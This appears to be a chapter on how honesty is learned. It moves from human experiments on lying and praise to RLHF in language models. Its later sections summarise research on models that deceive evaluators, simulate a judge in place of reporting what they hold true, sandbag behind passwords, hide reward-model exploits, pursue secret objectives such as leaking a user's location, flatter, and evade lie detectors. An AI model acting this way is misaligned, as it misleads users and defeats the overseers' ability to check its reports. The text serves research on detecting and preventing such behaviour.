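Goldman and Olsson offered autonomisation as a conjecture, and Wrenn notes that they gave no direct evidence for it. He suggests that it could work through *evaluative conditioning*, in which someone comes to like a thing more or less after repeatedly meeting it alongside something she already likes or dislikes. Advertisers rely on this when they show a product beside a beautiful landscape. Wrenn adds that people tend to credit their successes to their own skill and true beliefs and to blame their failures on circumstances. They would then especially notice true belief when things go well, and would learn to like it.

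Evaluative conditioning is well established. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average change in liking of about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The effect shrank but did not vanish after experimenters repeatedly showed people the first item without the pleasant or unpleasant one it had been paired with. This suggests that a liking for honesty could partly survive the end of praise. But *Changing Likes and Dislikes Through the Back Door* (Walther and colleagues, 2009) found that when people changed their opinion of the thing that had produced a liking, the liking changed too. If the clerk learned to like accuracy from an auditor she admired, and then discovered that he was a crook, she might like accuracy less.

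These experiments are still a long way from showing that people come to value truth for itself. Liking a picture a little more than before is different from being willing to give up money to be honest. Wrenn's explanation also has a weakness, because people can't directly perceive that their beliefs are true. They experience success together with the feeling of being right. Conditioning would teach them to enjoy that feeling, which they could also get by avoiding anyone who might correct them. The tendency to take credit for success makes this worse, since it also produces false beliefs.

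### Praise and praiseworthiness

The same problem arises when children are taught through approval. A child can learn to want approval itself or to want whatever deserves it. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought that people naturally want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody ever gives it. They also dread both being blamed and deserving blame.

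The two desires lead to the same conduct as long as praise goes to those who deserve it. Smith separated them by considering praise that rests on a mistake. He said a woman who wears make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, because they are not about her real complexion. He thought it a sign of weakness to enjoy such praise, and gave the example of a liar who tries to impress his companions with adventures he never had. Smith argued that the desire for approval alone would lead people only to fake virtue and hide their vices.

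The table applies his distinction to the warehouse clerk.

| Situation | If she wants only praise | If she wants to deserve praise |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor praises a count that she knows is wrong | She is pleased and says nothing | She gets no pleasure from it and corrects the figure |
| The auditor blames her for a count that she knows is right | She may change it to the figure he expects | The blame hurts, but she keeps her figure |
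| The stranger on the train asks about the novel | She lies, if he will think better of her for having read it | She tells the truth, if she thinks honesty deserves praise here |

The condition in the last row matters because a clerk who thinks a kind lie more admirable than an awkward truth could want to deserve praise and still tell the stranger what he hopes to hear. Even when she tells the truth, she may do so to be an honest person, as someone else might to honour her father. Her concern for truth would then be derivative, though it would not depend on any reward.

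Smith thought that when nobody is watching, people judge themselves by imagining how an impartial and well-informed observer would see them. This observer knows what they did, so they cannot win his approval by deceiving him. But children have to form their idea of this observer from the reactions of real people, who sometimes praise the wrong things. Smith denied that the desire to deserve praise comes entirely from the desire for praise. If he was right, approval teaches children what deserves praise, but they must already have some inclination to care about deserving it.

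### Lies that only show up in groups

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) tested what adults do when nobody is watching. They had students in Switzerland roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a number from one to five paid that many francs, while reporting a six paid nothing. A student who rolled a six could therefore report a five and collect 5 francs, and nobody could prove she had lied.

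The experimenters could not tell whether any particular student had lied, but they knew that if everyone was honest, about one-sixth of a large group would report each number. The table shows what 389 students reported. Its last column compares that expected share with the share who reported each number to give the largest proportion of those reports that is likely to have been true.

| Claimed payoff | Share if everyone were honest | Actual share | Likely true, at most |
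|---|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 16.7% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 1 franc | 16.7% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 2 francs | 16.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| 3 francs | 16.7% | 12.6% | 100% |
| 4 francs | 16.7% | 27.2% | 61% |
| 5 francs | 16.7% | 35.0% | 48% |

If everyone had been honest, about 65 people would have claimed 5 francs, but 136 did. That gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. In a group of six, two or more people would roll a five about a quarter of the time, so the same proportion of high claims would not show that anyone had lied.

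We can estimate how many students were honest from the share who reported a six, the roll that paid least. Students who rolled a six had the most to gain from lying, and those who rolled another number had no reason to report a six. About one honest student in six would roll a six, so if 6.4 per cent reported one, about 6 × 6.4 = 38 per cent were honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also estimated that about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. The others lied without claiming the maximum, which explains why so many claimed 4 francs.

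*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with similar designs, involving more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The students in the Swiss experiment were less honest and gave up about 60 per cent. Honest reports would have paid them 2.50 francs on average and the biggest lies would have paid 5, and they claimed about 3.50.

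Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated more in tasks like rolling dice for small sums also cheated more outside the laboratory. One of them, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), compared train and bus passengers who had paid their fares with passengers who had not.

### Being honest and looking honest

These results show that people don't always lie when it pays and nobody can catch them. They don't show that people value truth for itself, because people may fear looking like liars even when nobody can prove they lied. Given the answers in the table, an observer would think a claim of 5 francs was more likely false than true, and a claim of 4 more likely true than false. A student who rolled a six and claimed 4 therefore gave up 1 franc but looked more honest than if she had claimed 5.

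Someone who disliked lying but did not care how she looked would have less reason to lie for only part of the money. If every lie were equally bad to her, she would either tell the truth or claim the full 5 francs. She might still claim less if she thought big lies were worse than small ones, so partial lying does not prove that people care how they look. But Abeler and colleagues compared many possible explanations, ran new experiments to distinguish between them, and concluded that people's two main motives are wanting to be honest and wanting others to see them as honest.

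Neither motive was enough alone. The three-quarters figure therefore cannot be used to measure intrinsic concern, because some of the honesty comes from concern for reputation. In terms of the earlier model, the experimenters removed the penalty for lying, but participants still expected a small reward for seeming honest.

López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth?*, tried to isolate a dislike of lying that does not depend on the consequences. In their task, none of the other motives researchers had proposed would lead anyone to tell the truth. More than a third of participants told the truth anyway. This is good evidence that some people have such a dislike, but the inference depends on the list of other motives being complete. Most participants lied, or at least did not dislike lying enough for it to affect what they did.

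People may also want to look honest to themselves. In *Justified Ethicality*, Shalvi and colleagues (2011) let some participants roll the die several times, although only the first roll counted. These participants reported higher numbers than those who rolled only once. Having seen a high number seems to have made it easier to report one, even though it came from a roll that didn't count. Someone who cared only about money would not need this excuse, because the lie was equally safe in both groups, and it would hardly satisfy someone who cared about truth.

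### Punishing and persuading children

Experiments with children come closer to showing how upbringing affects honesty. Typically, a researcher tells a child not to peek at a hidden toy, then leaves her alone with it. Most children peek. The researcher, who has filmed this, then comes back and asks the child whether she peeked.

*A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (Talwar and Lee, 2011) used this game with three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which punished children harshly. Most of the children at both schools peeked, but those from the harsh school were more likely to deny it and better at keeping up the lie when questioned further. Families were not assigned to the schools at random, so other differences between the two groups might explain part of the result.

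In *The Effects of Punishment and Appeals for Honesty on Children's Truth-telling Behavior*, Talwar, Arruda and Yachison (2015) tested ways of encouraging honesty in 372 children aged four to eight. They told some children that telling the truth would make the researcher happy, and others that it would make them happy with themselves. Children who heard that the researcher would be happy told the truth more often than children who heard no appeal. The appeal to children's own standards worked better when they did not expect punishment than when they did.

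The two appeals roughly match Smith's two desires. The promise of pleasing the researcher gives a child a reason to be honest with the researcher, but not with someone who would prefer a lie. The other appeal could apply anywhere, but a threat weakened it, which may be more revealing. A frightened child thinks about what will happen to her, which leaves her less attention for what she would think of herself.

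Experiments with stories have a similar limitation. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee and colleagues (2014) read stories to children aged three to seven before asking about the toy. The tale of George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting that he cut down a cherry tree, made them more honest. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer for their lies, did not. Children seem to respond better to praise for honesty than to warnings about lying. But a child who has just heard about Washington may simply expect the same praise, and the researchers measured honesty only minutes after the story. None of these experiments later tested the children in situations where nobody would approve of the truth.

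### Rewards that weaken an interest

Rewarding an activity sometimes makes it less attractive in itself, the opposite of what Mill and Allport expected. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, they put the pens out again without offering any reward. The children who had expected a certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 or 18 per cent for the other two groups.

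Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. The usual explanation is that a child who draws for a prize concludes that she was drawing because of the prize, and loses interest when there is no prize. The surprise certificate had no such effect because the children who got it could not have been drawing for it.

Later researchers disagreed about how often rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest, except when people expect a material reward simply for doing a task. But Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments and found that most kinds of expected material reward reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting activity. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 that the harm was limited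 to certain reward arrangements, and that rewards could increase people's interest in tasks they had found dull.

Both sides found that an expected material reward can weaken an existing interest under some conditions, and neither found that praise generally does so. Deci and colleagues found that praise tended to increase interest, though not reliably in children, and warned that praise could do harm if people felt controlled by it. So an employer who pays an already honest clerk for each accurate count may be taking a bigger risk than a parent who praises a child for owning up.

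Suppose the clerk begins with *v* = 3 and her employer pays her for accuracy for a year. If the payments lead her to think of accuracy as something she does for money, her *v* might fall to 1. Nobody would notice the change while the payments continued. When they stopped, she would lie to the stranger on the train for a gain of 2, though a year earlier she would have told him the truth. A clerk who began with *v* = 0 would have no concern for truth to lose, and the payments might start the process that Mill described.

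Unlike drawing, telling the truth often isn't fun. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied something closer to an obligation. Several Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents rose. It stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The parents had apparently come to see lateness as something they could buy. If penalties for lying have a similar effect, a person might start to ask whether a lie is worth the penalty. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured truthfulness.

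### Telling concern from habit

Habit might explain the truth-telling in the die-roll experiments that reputation cannot easily explain. Most people have answered simple questions truthfully all their lives, so a student who rolled a six could report it without considering a lie.

One way to test this is to raise the stakes, since a large enough bribe should get anyone to lie except a purely habitual truth-teller. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied about as much when the largest possible payoff was around 50 dollars as when it was a few cents. If people's weights were spread evenly over that range, many more should have lied for the larger sums. The honest ones may therefore have a very high *v*, or they may not be weighing anything. Larger claims may also look more suspicious, so that concern for reputation grows with the stakes and hides the effect.

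Another test is to hurry or distract people so that they have to rely on their first impulse. If honesty were mainly a habit, this should make them more honest. Köbis and colleagues (2019) combined experiments of this kind in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* and found that people who had to answer intuitively lied more when their lies harmed nobody in particular. Having to answer intuitively made no clear difference when there was an identifiable victim. This suggests that many people have to restrain an impulse to lie for money, which is hard to explain if their honesty is automatic. These results fit better with a concern that people have to bring to mind, though it could be a concern for truth, fairness, or what kind of person they are.

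Some adults probably have a motive to tell the truth that does not depend on rewards from other people. Because the experiments measure groups, they cannot identify these adults, and they reveal little about how the motive arose. A direct test of Mill's theory would require recording the praise a group of children received for honesty and then the reports the same people made in private as adults, and nobody has done this.

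All this evidence also concerns Sincerity. The students could see which number they had rolled, and the children knew whether they had peeked, so nobody had to work to find out the truth. An experiment on Accuracy would have to make the truth hard to discover and falsehood pleasant to believe, then leave people alone to decide how carefully to look.

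## What approval rewards when the approver can be wrong

A test like the one Mill's theory needs is easier to run on a language model than on a child, because developers choose the model's rewards in training and can ask it anything afterwards. Those rewards favour the truth only when the evaluator recognises it.

### How feedback training works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers take an enormous amount of writing and adjust the model's numbers until it is good at guessing the next word, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of approval training with three steps:

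1. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one. People do this for many thousands of questions.
2. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

In the second step, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

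eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. In the third step, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the algorithm may find strange text that happens to score well.

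No step in training on human approval measures truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correctness, but establishing it may take several experts with unlimited time, so they ask one person in a hurry. Asking a person about every answer is also too expensive, so they use the reward model instead. Training therefore rewards answers for seeming true to the evaluator, and the evaluator's weaknesses carry over at each stage. Hurried people tend to approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering, so the reward model learns to give such answers high scores, and the language model learns to write them.

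### A thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator approves an answer whenever it matches his own opinion. He is wrong about 100 of the questions. A model's *honesty* is the agreement between what it says and what tests indicate it holds true, whether or not that is correct. For simplicity, assume that what this model holds true is always correct.

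Suppose a model that reports what it believes gets approval 900 times, while one that predicts the evaluator's opinion and repeats it gets approval 1,000 times. Training strengthens whatever gets more approval, so it favours the second model.

The developer might respond by keeping only the 500 questions the evaluator can verify. The evaluator's mistakes are all among the other 500, so both models now win approval 500 times. Neither deceiving him nor being honest now earns extra approval. The table shows what happens when the two models later answer the questions the developer left out.

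| | Reports what it holds true | Predicts the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers, all 1,000 questions | 900 | 1,000 |
| Approved answers, the 500 he can verify | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers, the other 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Approved answers, the other 500 | 400 | 500 |

If the evaluator compared the two models on the harder questions, he would conclude that the honest one was worse.

Real models cannot predict people perfectly. A model that predicts the evaluator correctly on a share *q* of the 1,000 questions wins 1,000*q* approvals, so it beats an honest model's 900 only if *q* is above 0.9. Suppose 5 mistakes go unnoticed among the 500 verified questions. An honest model then wins 495 approvals, and a model has to predict the evaluator correctly more than 99 per cent of the time to do better. Cleaner data makes deception harder to learn, even when some mistakes remain.

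Deception wins more approvals only if the evaluator's errors are predictable, for example because he believes a common myth or trusts confident prose. If he is just tired and presses the wrong button on one question in ten, no model can foresee which answers he will misjudge. The true answer is then always the one he is most likely to approve, so both models give the same answers and win about 900 approvals.

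### Reporting what one knows and simulating the judge

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, raised this problem in 2021 in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He asked whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also be honest where they can't.

His example is a model that has learned to predict French and English text. To predict French well, it has to pick up something about grammar, word meanings, and tone. Suppose its developers can check its explanations of grammar with a textbook and of words with a dictionary, but can't check what it says about tone. They can still reward plausible answers. If they ask whether an author is angry or sad and the model translates a word instead, they know the answer is bad. If it says a certain phrase suggests sadness, they can see that this is the right kind of answer but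 not whether it is true.

A model trained this way may report what it has picked up about tone, or it may make up convincing explanations. Christiano proposed an experiment in which bilingual speakers would grade the answers about tone afterwards. He guessed that training on grammar and words alone would not produce honest answers about tone, and that adding the plausibility check would make success much more likely. Even so, he put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50 per cent at most.

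Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked out a more detailed case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the cameras will show after each thing it might do. Its developers add a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on break-ins simple enough for people to follow. Two very different reporters would do perfectly well in this training:

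- The *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that.

If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The system may have predicted the whole theft, since it has to account for the tampering to predict the picture.

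The human simulator scores better than the honest reporter if people mislabel even one training case, because it copies their mistake; otherwise the two score the same. The vault system already tracks the facts accurately, so training it to predict better would not help. The developers need a way to secure what Williams calls Sincerity.

### What might break the tie

When two ways of answering earn the same reward, simplicity may determine which one the model learns, because training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones. "Answer as well as you can" sounds simpler than "work out what a person would say and repeat it". In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many optimistic researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly.

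But a rule that is short in English may be complicated for the model. Suppose the vault system tracks what is at every point in space. To say where the diamond is, the direct translator must search those points and match the result to a phrase such as "in the robber's pack". The less the system's way of representing the world resembles ours, the more work translation takes. Simulating people may take little extra work if the system's job already involves predicting them. A reader of Christiano's post added that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a model that has to match a person's exact words must learn how people think even if it is honest. Christiano suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, but was not sure this would solve the problem.

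Developers can also try to break the tie. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to do this and looked for a case where each would fail. One idea was to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the system's prediction. The direct translator can answer as soon as the system has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator usually has to wait for the predicted footage. But suppose the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The system then works out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether he takes it, so a dishonest reporter can say "safe" sooner than an honest one can answer.

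Another idea was to compare answers about nearly identical break-ins. A human simulator might be exposed by reporting tampering when the footage revealed it and denying it when the footage didn't. A cleverer reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, though Christiano and colleagues said their argument for this was far from conclusive. Other researchers proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were harder to predict, reasoning that a human simulator's answers vary too little. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes the objection that a reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the footage.

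These counterexamples are possible cases, not predictions. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the system reasoned, so they rejected a proposal once they found one counterexample. A method that fails their test might still work on most real models.

When approval rewards honesty and simulating the evaluator equally, pretraining could favor either one. Christiano pointed out that honest explanations of French sentences resemble text that models were trained on, whereas convincing false ones do not, so honesty might be easier for his model to learn. He considered this a weakness of his experiment, because nobody has written honest explanations of things that no human knows. But pretraining also teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes, which is a good start towards simulating an evaluator.

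The order of training matters because the algorithm changes the model's numbers in small steps from their current values. Suppose the developer trains on all 1,000 questions and then on the 500 verified ones. The first stage favours predicting the evaluator, and the second doesn't correct this because the model already gets full marks on the verified questions. If he uses the verified questions first, an honest model can come through that stage unchanged, but training on the full set will then push it towards the evaluator's mistakes. So clean data can preserve a model's existing honesty, perhaps gained from training aimed directly at honesty, but it cannot be relied on to create it.

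### Being shaped by approval and wanting approval

Approval can shape a model's behaviour without the model seeking approval. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores, and those tendencies need not involve any concern for scores. This is the distinction between a motive's function and its content, which Queloz used to defend Williams. Here, a model "wants" something only in the sense that its behaviour would still track that thing if it no longer coincided with anything else.

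The table compares three models that would be indistinguishable on questions that the evaluator can verify.

| Situation | Tells the truth for its own sake | Wants to please the listener | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can verify the answer | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| Nobody is scoring, and the listener hopes to hear something false | True answer | False answer | No reason either way |
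| A fault in the scoring gives full marks for "yes" | True answer | Whatever the listener hopes for | "Yes" |

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers the general principle that we should expect AIs to have motivations whose resulting behaviour causes those motivations to be selected. All three models in the table fit this principle.

Some researchers expect training to produce reward-seekers. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means, whereas a model that ultimately wanted something else, such as influence after training, would have to work out each time that a high score would help it. Varied training may also favour reward-seeking. Politeness earns approval in conversation and careful testing does in programming, but trying to score well helps with every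 task, so every task could strengthen it. *Physics of RL* formalises this idea, which depends on whether what a model learns in one task carries over to others. It adds that some motivations may lead to faster improvement than others. For example, a model that reasons explicitly about reward might start out badly but find better strategies sooner.

*Fitness-Seekers* acknowledges that the argument from simplicity supports several related motives equally well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes its analysis as speculation about the future, says the classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, but notes that a model might instead seek to have each individual action reinforced. Others expect *schemers*, which score well in training to gain influence later, because many different long-term goals would lead a model to do this. A reader of *The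 behavioral selection model* objected that counting possible motives proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn, and that objection applies to much of this debate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which is an important influence.

A model can also give answers that people want to hear without seeking reward. Christiano thought a model could acquire a basic tendency to do so without planning ahead or understanding how its training worked. The arguments for reward-seeking show that it is possible and give some reasons to expect it. There is stronger reason to expect models to learn an evaluator's predictable mistakes, because that prediction requires no assumption about motives and researchers have tested it directly.

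### A judge that was wrong about fruit

In *Tall Tales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues deliberately trained models with a mistaken evaluator. They used short passages with questions about them, and added new ones about fruit, a subject about which the models would have learned mostly true things in pretraining. They trained one automatic judge on correct labels. For a second, they flipped the labels on every fruit question, so it approved false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else. They then used the second judge to train question-answering models of several sizes on about 2,600 examples, varying the share of fruit questions from none to all.

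When the training mixed fruit with other subjects, larger models were better at limiting their false answers to fruit and needed fewer fruit questions to learn this. They came close to the model in the earlier example that predicts the evaluator's judgments and always gets approval.

When all the training questions were about fruit, the models gave false answers about other subjects too. Llama-2-7B answered only 15 per cent of the test questions truthfully, although half the test questions had nothing to do with fruit. An exact simulation of the judge would have answered that half truthfully. The model seems to have learned a broader rule, something like "contradict the passage", which earned just as much reward in training. So a model that learns from a mistaken judge may end up neither honest nor a good simulator of the judge.

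The models retained some ability to answer correctly. Putting two correctly answered questions on other subjects before each test question raised Llama-2-7B's truthfulness from 15 to 48 per cent, and that of GPT-3.5, a larger model, from 13 to 27 per cent.

The researchers also changed the passages to test whether a model believed its false answers. After reading that apples have low potassium, GPT-3.5 answered that they have high potassium. After reading that they have high potassium, it answered that they are not a good source. It could contradict both passages only by responding to their content. Other results were less clear. GPT-3.5 maintained that bananas are green whatever colour the passage gave. But when asked what to paint, it suggested an apple for a child who liked yellow and a banana for an artist who wanted a splash of yellow. These examples are anecdotal, as Hofstätter and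 colleagues say. The experiment shows what models can learn from a judge with a consistent bias, but it doesn't measure how often human evaluators have such a bias, because the researchers introduced it themselves.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen and colleagues used real people as evaluators and did not set out to mislead them. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, since evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups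 earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models supported wrong answers with invented statistics that people found convincing, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

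Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions they examined could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the stories. Because the language model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward only convincing arguments. In their own runs of the original code, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

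They then repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, while in the original study it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained a model for only one of the three cases. They accept that feedback training creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products whose developers trained on users' reactions. But given their results, the original study is good evidence that models learn to persuade when they cannot find the truth and their evaluators cannot recognise it, and much weaker evidence that they do so when the truth is available and earns approval.

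### Indifference to truth, and flattery

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. In the main experiment, a model helped a shopper choose between three products. The shopper wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the model knew about the cheapest product and recorded whether it told the shopper that the product had the feature. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after training that rewarded immediate satisfaction.

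| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of its replies received the top satisfaction rating. The raters could not see the features, so a pleasing claim looked as good to them as an accurate one.

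The model might have come to hold these claims true, so Liang and colleagues also asked it about the products in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to each statement as a measure of what it held true. They then calculated

index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and what the model claimed. If the claims follow the probabilities perfectly, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If the two are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it held true would have an *r* of −1, so its index would also be 0, because it has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it. The index therefore measures indifference to truth, not falsehood, and it rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly not become confused about the facts but had become less committed to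 reporting them. This depends on treating its multiple-choice answers as a guide to what it holds true, although they too are only answers.

Training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Each use did almost twice as much harm after training as before, as measured by how well shoppers' choices served them. An evaluator who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss the paltering.

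Paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unsupported claims each rose by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shopping task, but by only 4 to 10 points in two broader sets of questions. People agreed very little about which replies counted as bullshit, so these figures are less certain than the results for the shopping claims, where the facts were known.

*Sycophancy* is flattery or agreement meant to please the listener, and Liang and colleagues count it as another form of bullshit. When evaluators disagree, predicting what each one will approve of amounts to sycophancy. If half of them favour one party and half the other, no fixed answer about politics will please them all, but a model can do better by picking up clues to each person's views. In a separate test, the researchers added left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoints to political questions. The share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that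 contained empty rhetoric rose from 4 to 36 per cent, and the share that contained paltering rose from 0 to 19 per cent. This shows that the model's answers depended on the viewpoint in the question, but the researchers did not test the same model without feedback training, so they can't tell whether that training was responsible.

Better tools for evaluators may not remove the problem. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that adding an automatic lie detector to preference learning can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how developers set up the training.

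## Experiments that train honesty in one setting and test it in another

Researchers have run many experiments on Christiano's question of whether honesty carries over from questions people can check to ones they can't. They usually *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and then test it in a different situation where it would normally lie. If the model already told the truth in that situation before fine-tuning, a truthful result is little evidence that the training worked.

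### Honest answers to prompts that invite lies

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied Claude models, which the American company Anthropic makes. They fine-tuned the models on prompts that encouraged deception, each paired with an honest answer, and then tested them in five unrelated settings:

- A model answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asked neutrally, but wrongly when the user implied a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's Wi-Fi password.
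- A model had learned to solve mathematics problems well if the prompt contained a password, and badly if it didn't.
- A model had learned to follow encrypted instructions and to deny knowing of any.
- A model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this goal.
- Instructions gave a model a role in which lying was useful. This setting comes from a benchmark called MASK.

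On average, the models answered honestly 27 per cent of the time before the honesty training and 52 per cent afterwards, or 65 per cent when the prompt also encouraged honesty. The training examples were unrelated to the test settings, so they can't have taught the models the right answers there. In three of the settings, the model had been trained to lie before it received the honesty training.

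Some of these results should be read with caution. Wang and colleagues kept only Wi-Fi-style questions that the model answered wrongly when the user implied harm, so its honesty in that setting started at zero. Any training that made its answers more random might have raised the score, since a guess between two options is right half the time. The researchers also started the model's reply with an opening bracket, which pushed it to choose an option when it would otherwise often have refused to answer.

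It is less clear that the model with the password was lying. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, that message called the solution wrong after 77 per cent of wrong solutions, but also after 40 per cent of correct ones. The model could therefore tell wrong solutions from correct ones to some extent, but not reliably.

Dishonesty that researchers add to a model with a little fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by using models that Chinese developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. These models often make false claims about the censored subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have the correct information.

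Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on general honesty examples that never touched the censored subjects, then asked them 90 questions about those subjects. The fine-tuning was one of the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, but no technique removed all the false ones. Letting the model continue a plain document instead of replying as an assistant was also reliable, and it required no training. This suggests that the developers' training had affected how the model behaves in conversation more than what it knows.

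### Teaching a model to own up

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model on a much simpler task than the one they tested it on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short conversations about 385 high-school questions. In each conversation, the model answered a question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model's first answer was wrong in half the conversations.

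The tests were tasks of 20 to 150 turns in which hidden instructions gave the model a secret objective and told the model not to reveal it. In one task the model arranged travel for conference visitors and had to book American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip and passed the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

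They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *f* + *m*),

where *a* is the number of true admissions, *f* the number of false ones, and *m* the number of secret objectives the model failed to admit. A model that admitted 98 out of 100 secret objectives, and falsely admitted one in 100 innocent tasks, would score 196/199, or about 0.98. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before the training, because it always denied having a secret objective, and 0.98 afterwards. Under further questioning it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, where it had previously revealed none. It still pursued the secret objectives about as successfully as before.

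Owning up also meant disobeying the hidden instructions, so the training might have made the model less obedient rather than more honest. In a separate test, the model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request in 61 per cent of cases, down from 72 per cent before the training. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience is the main explanation, and the drop does look too small to explain the change from constant denial to almost constant admission. But their tests cannot rule out that it contributed.

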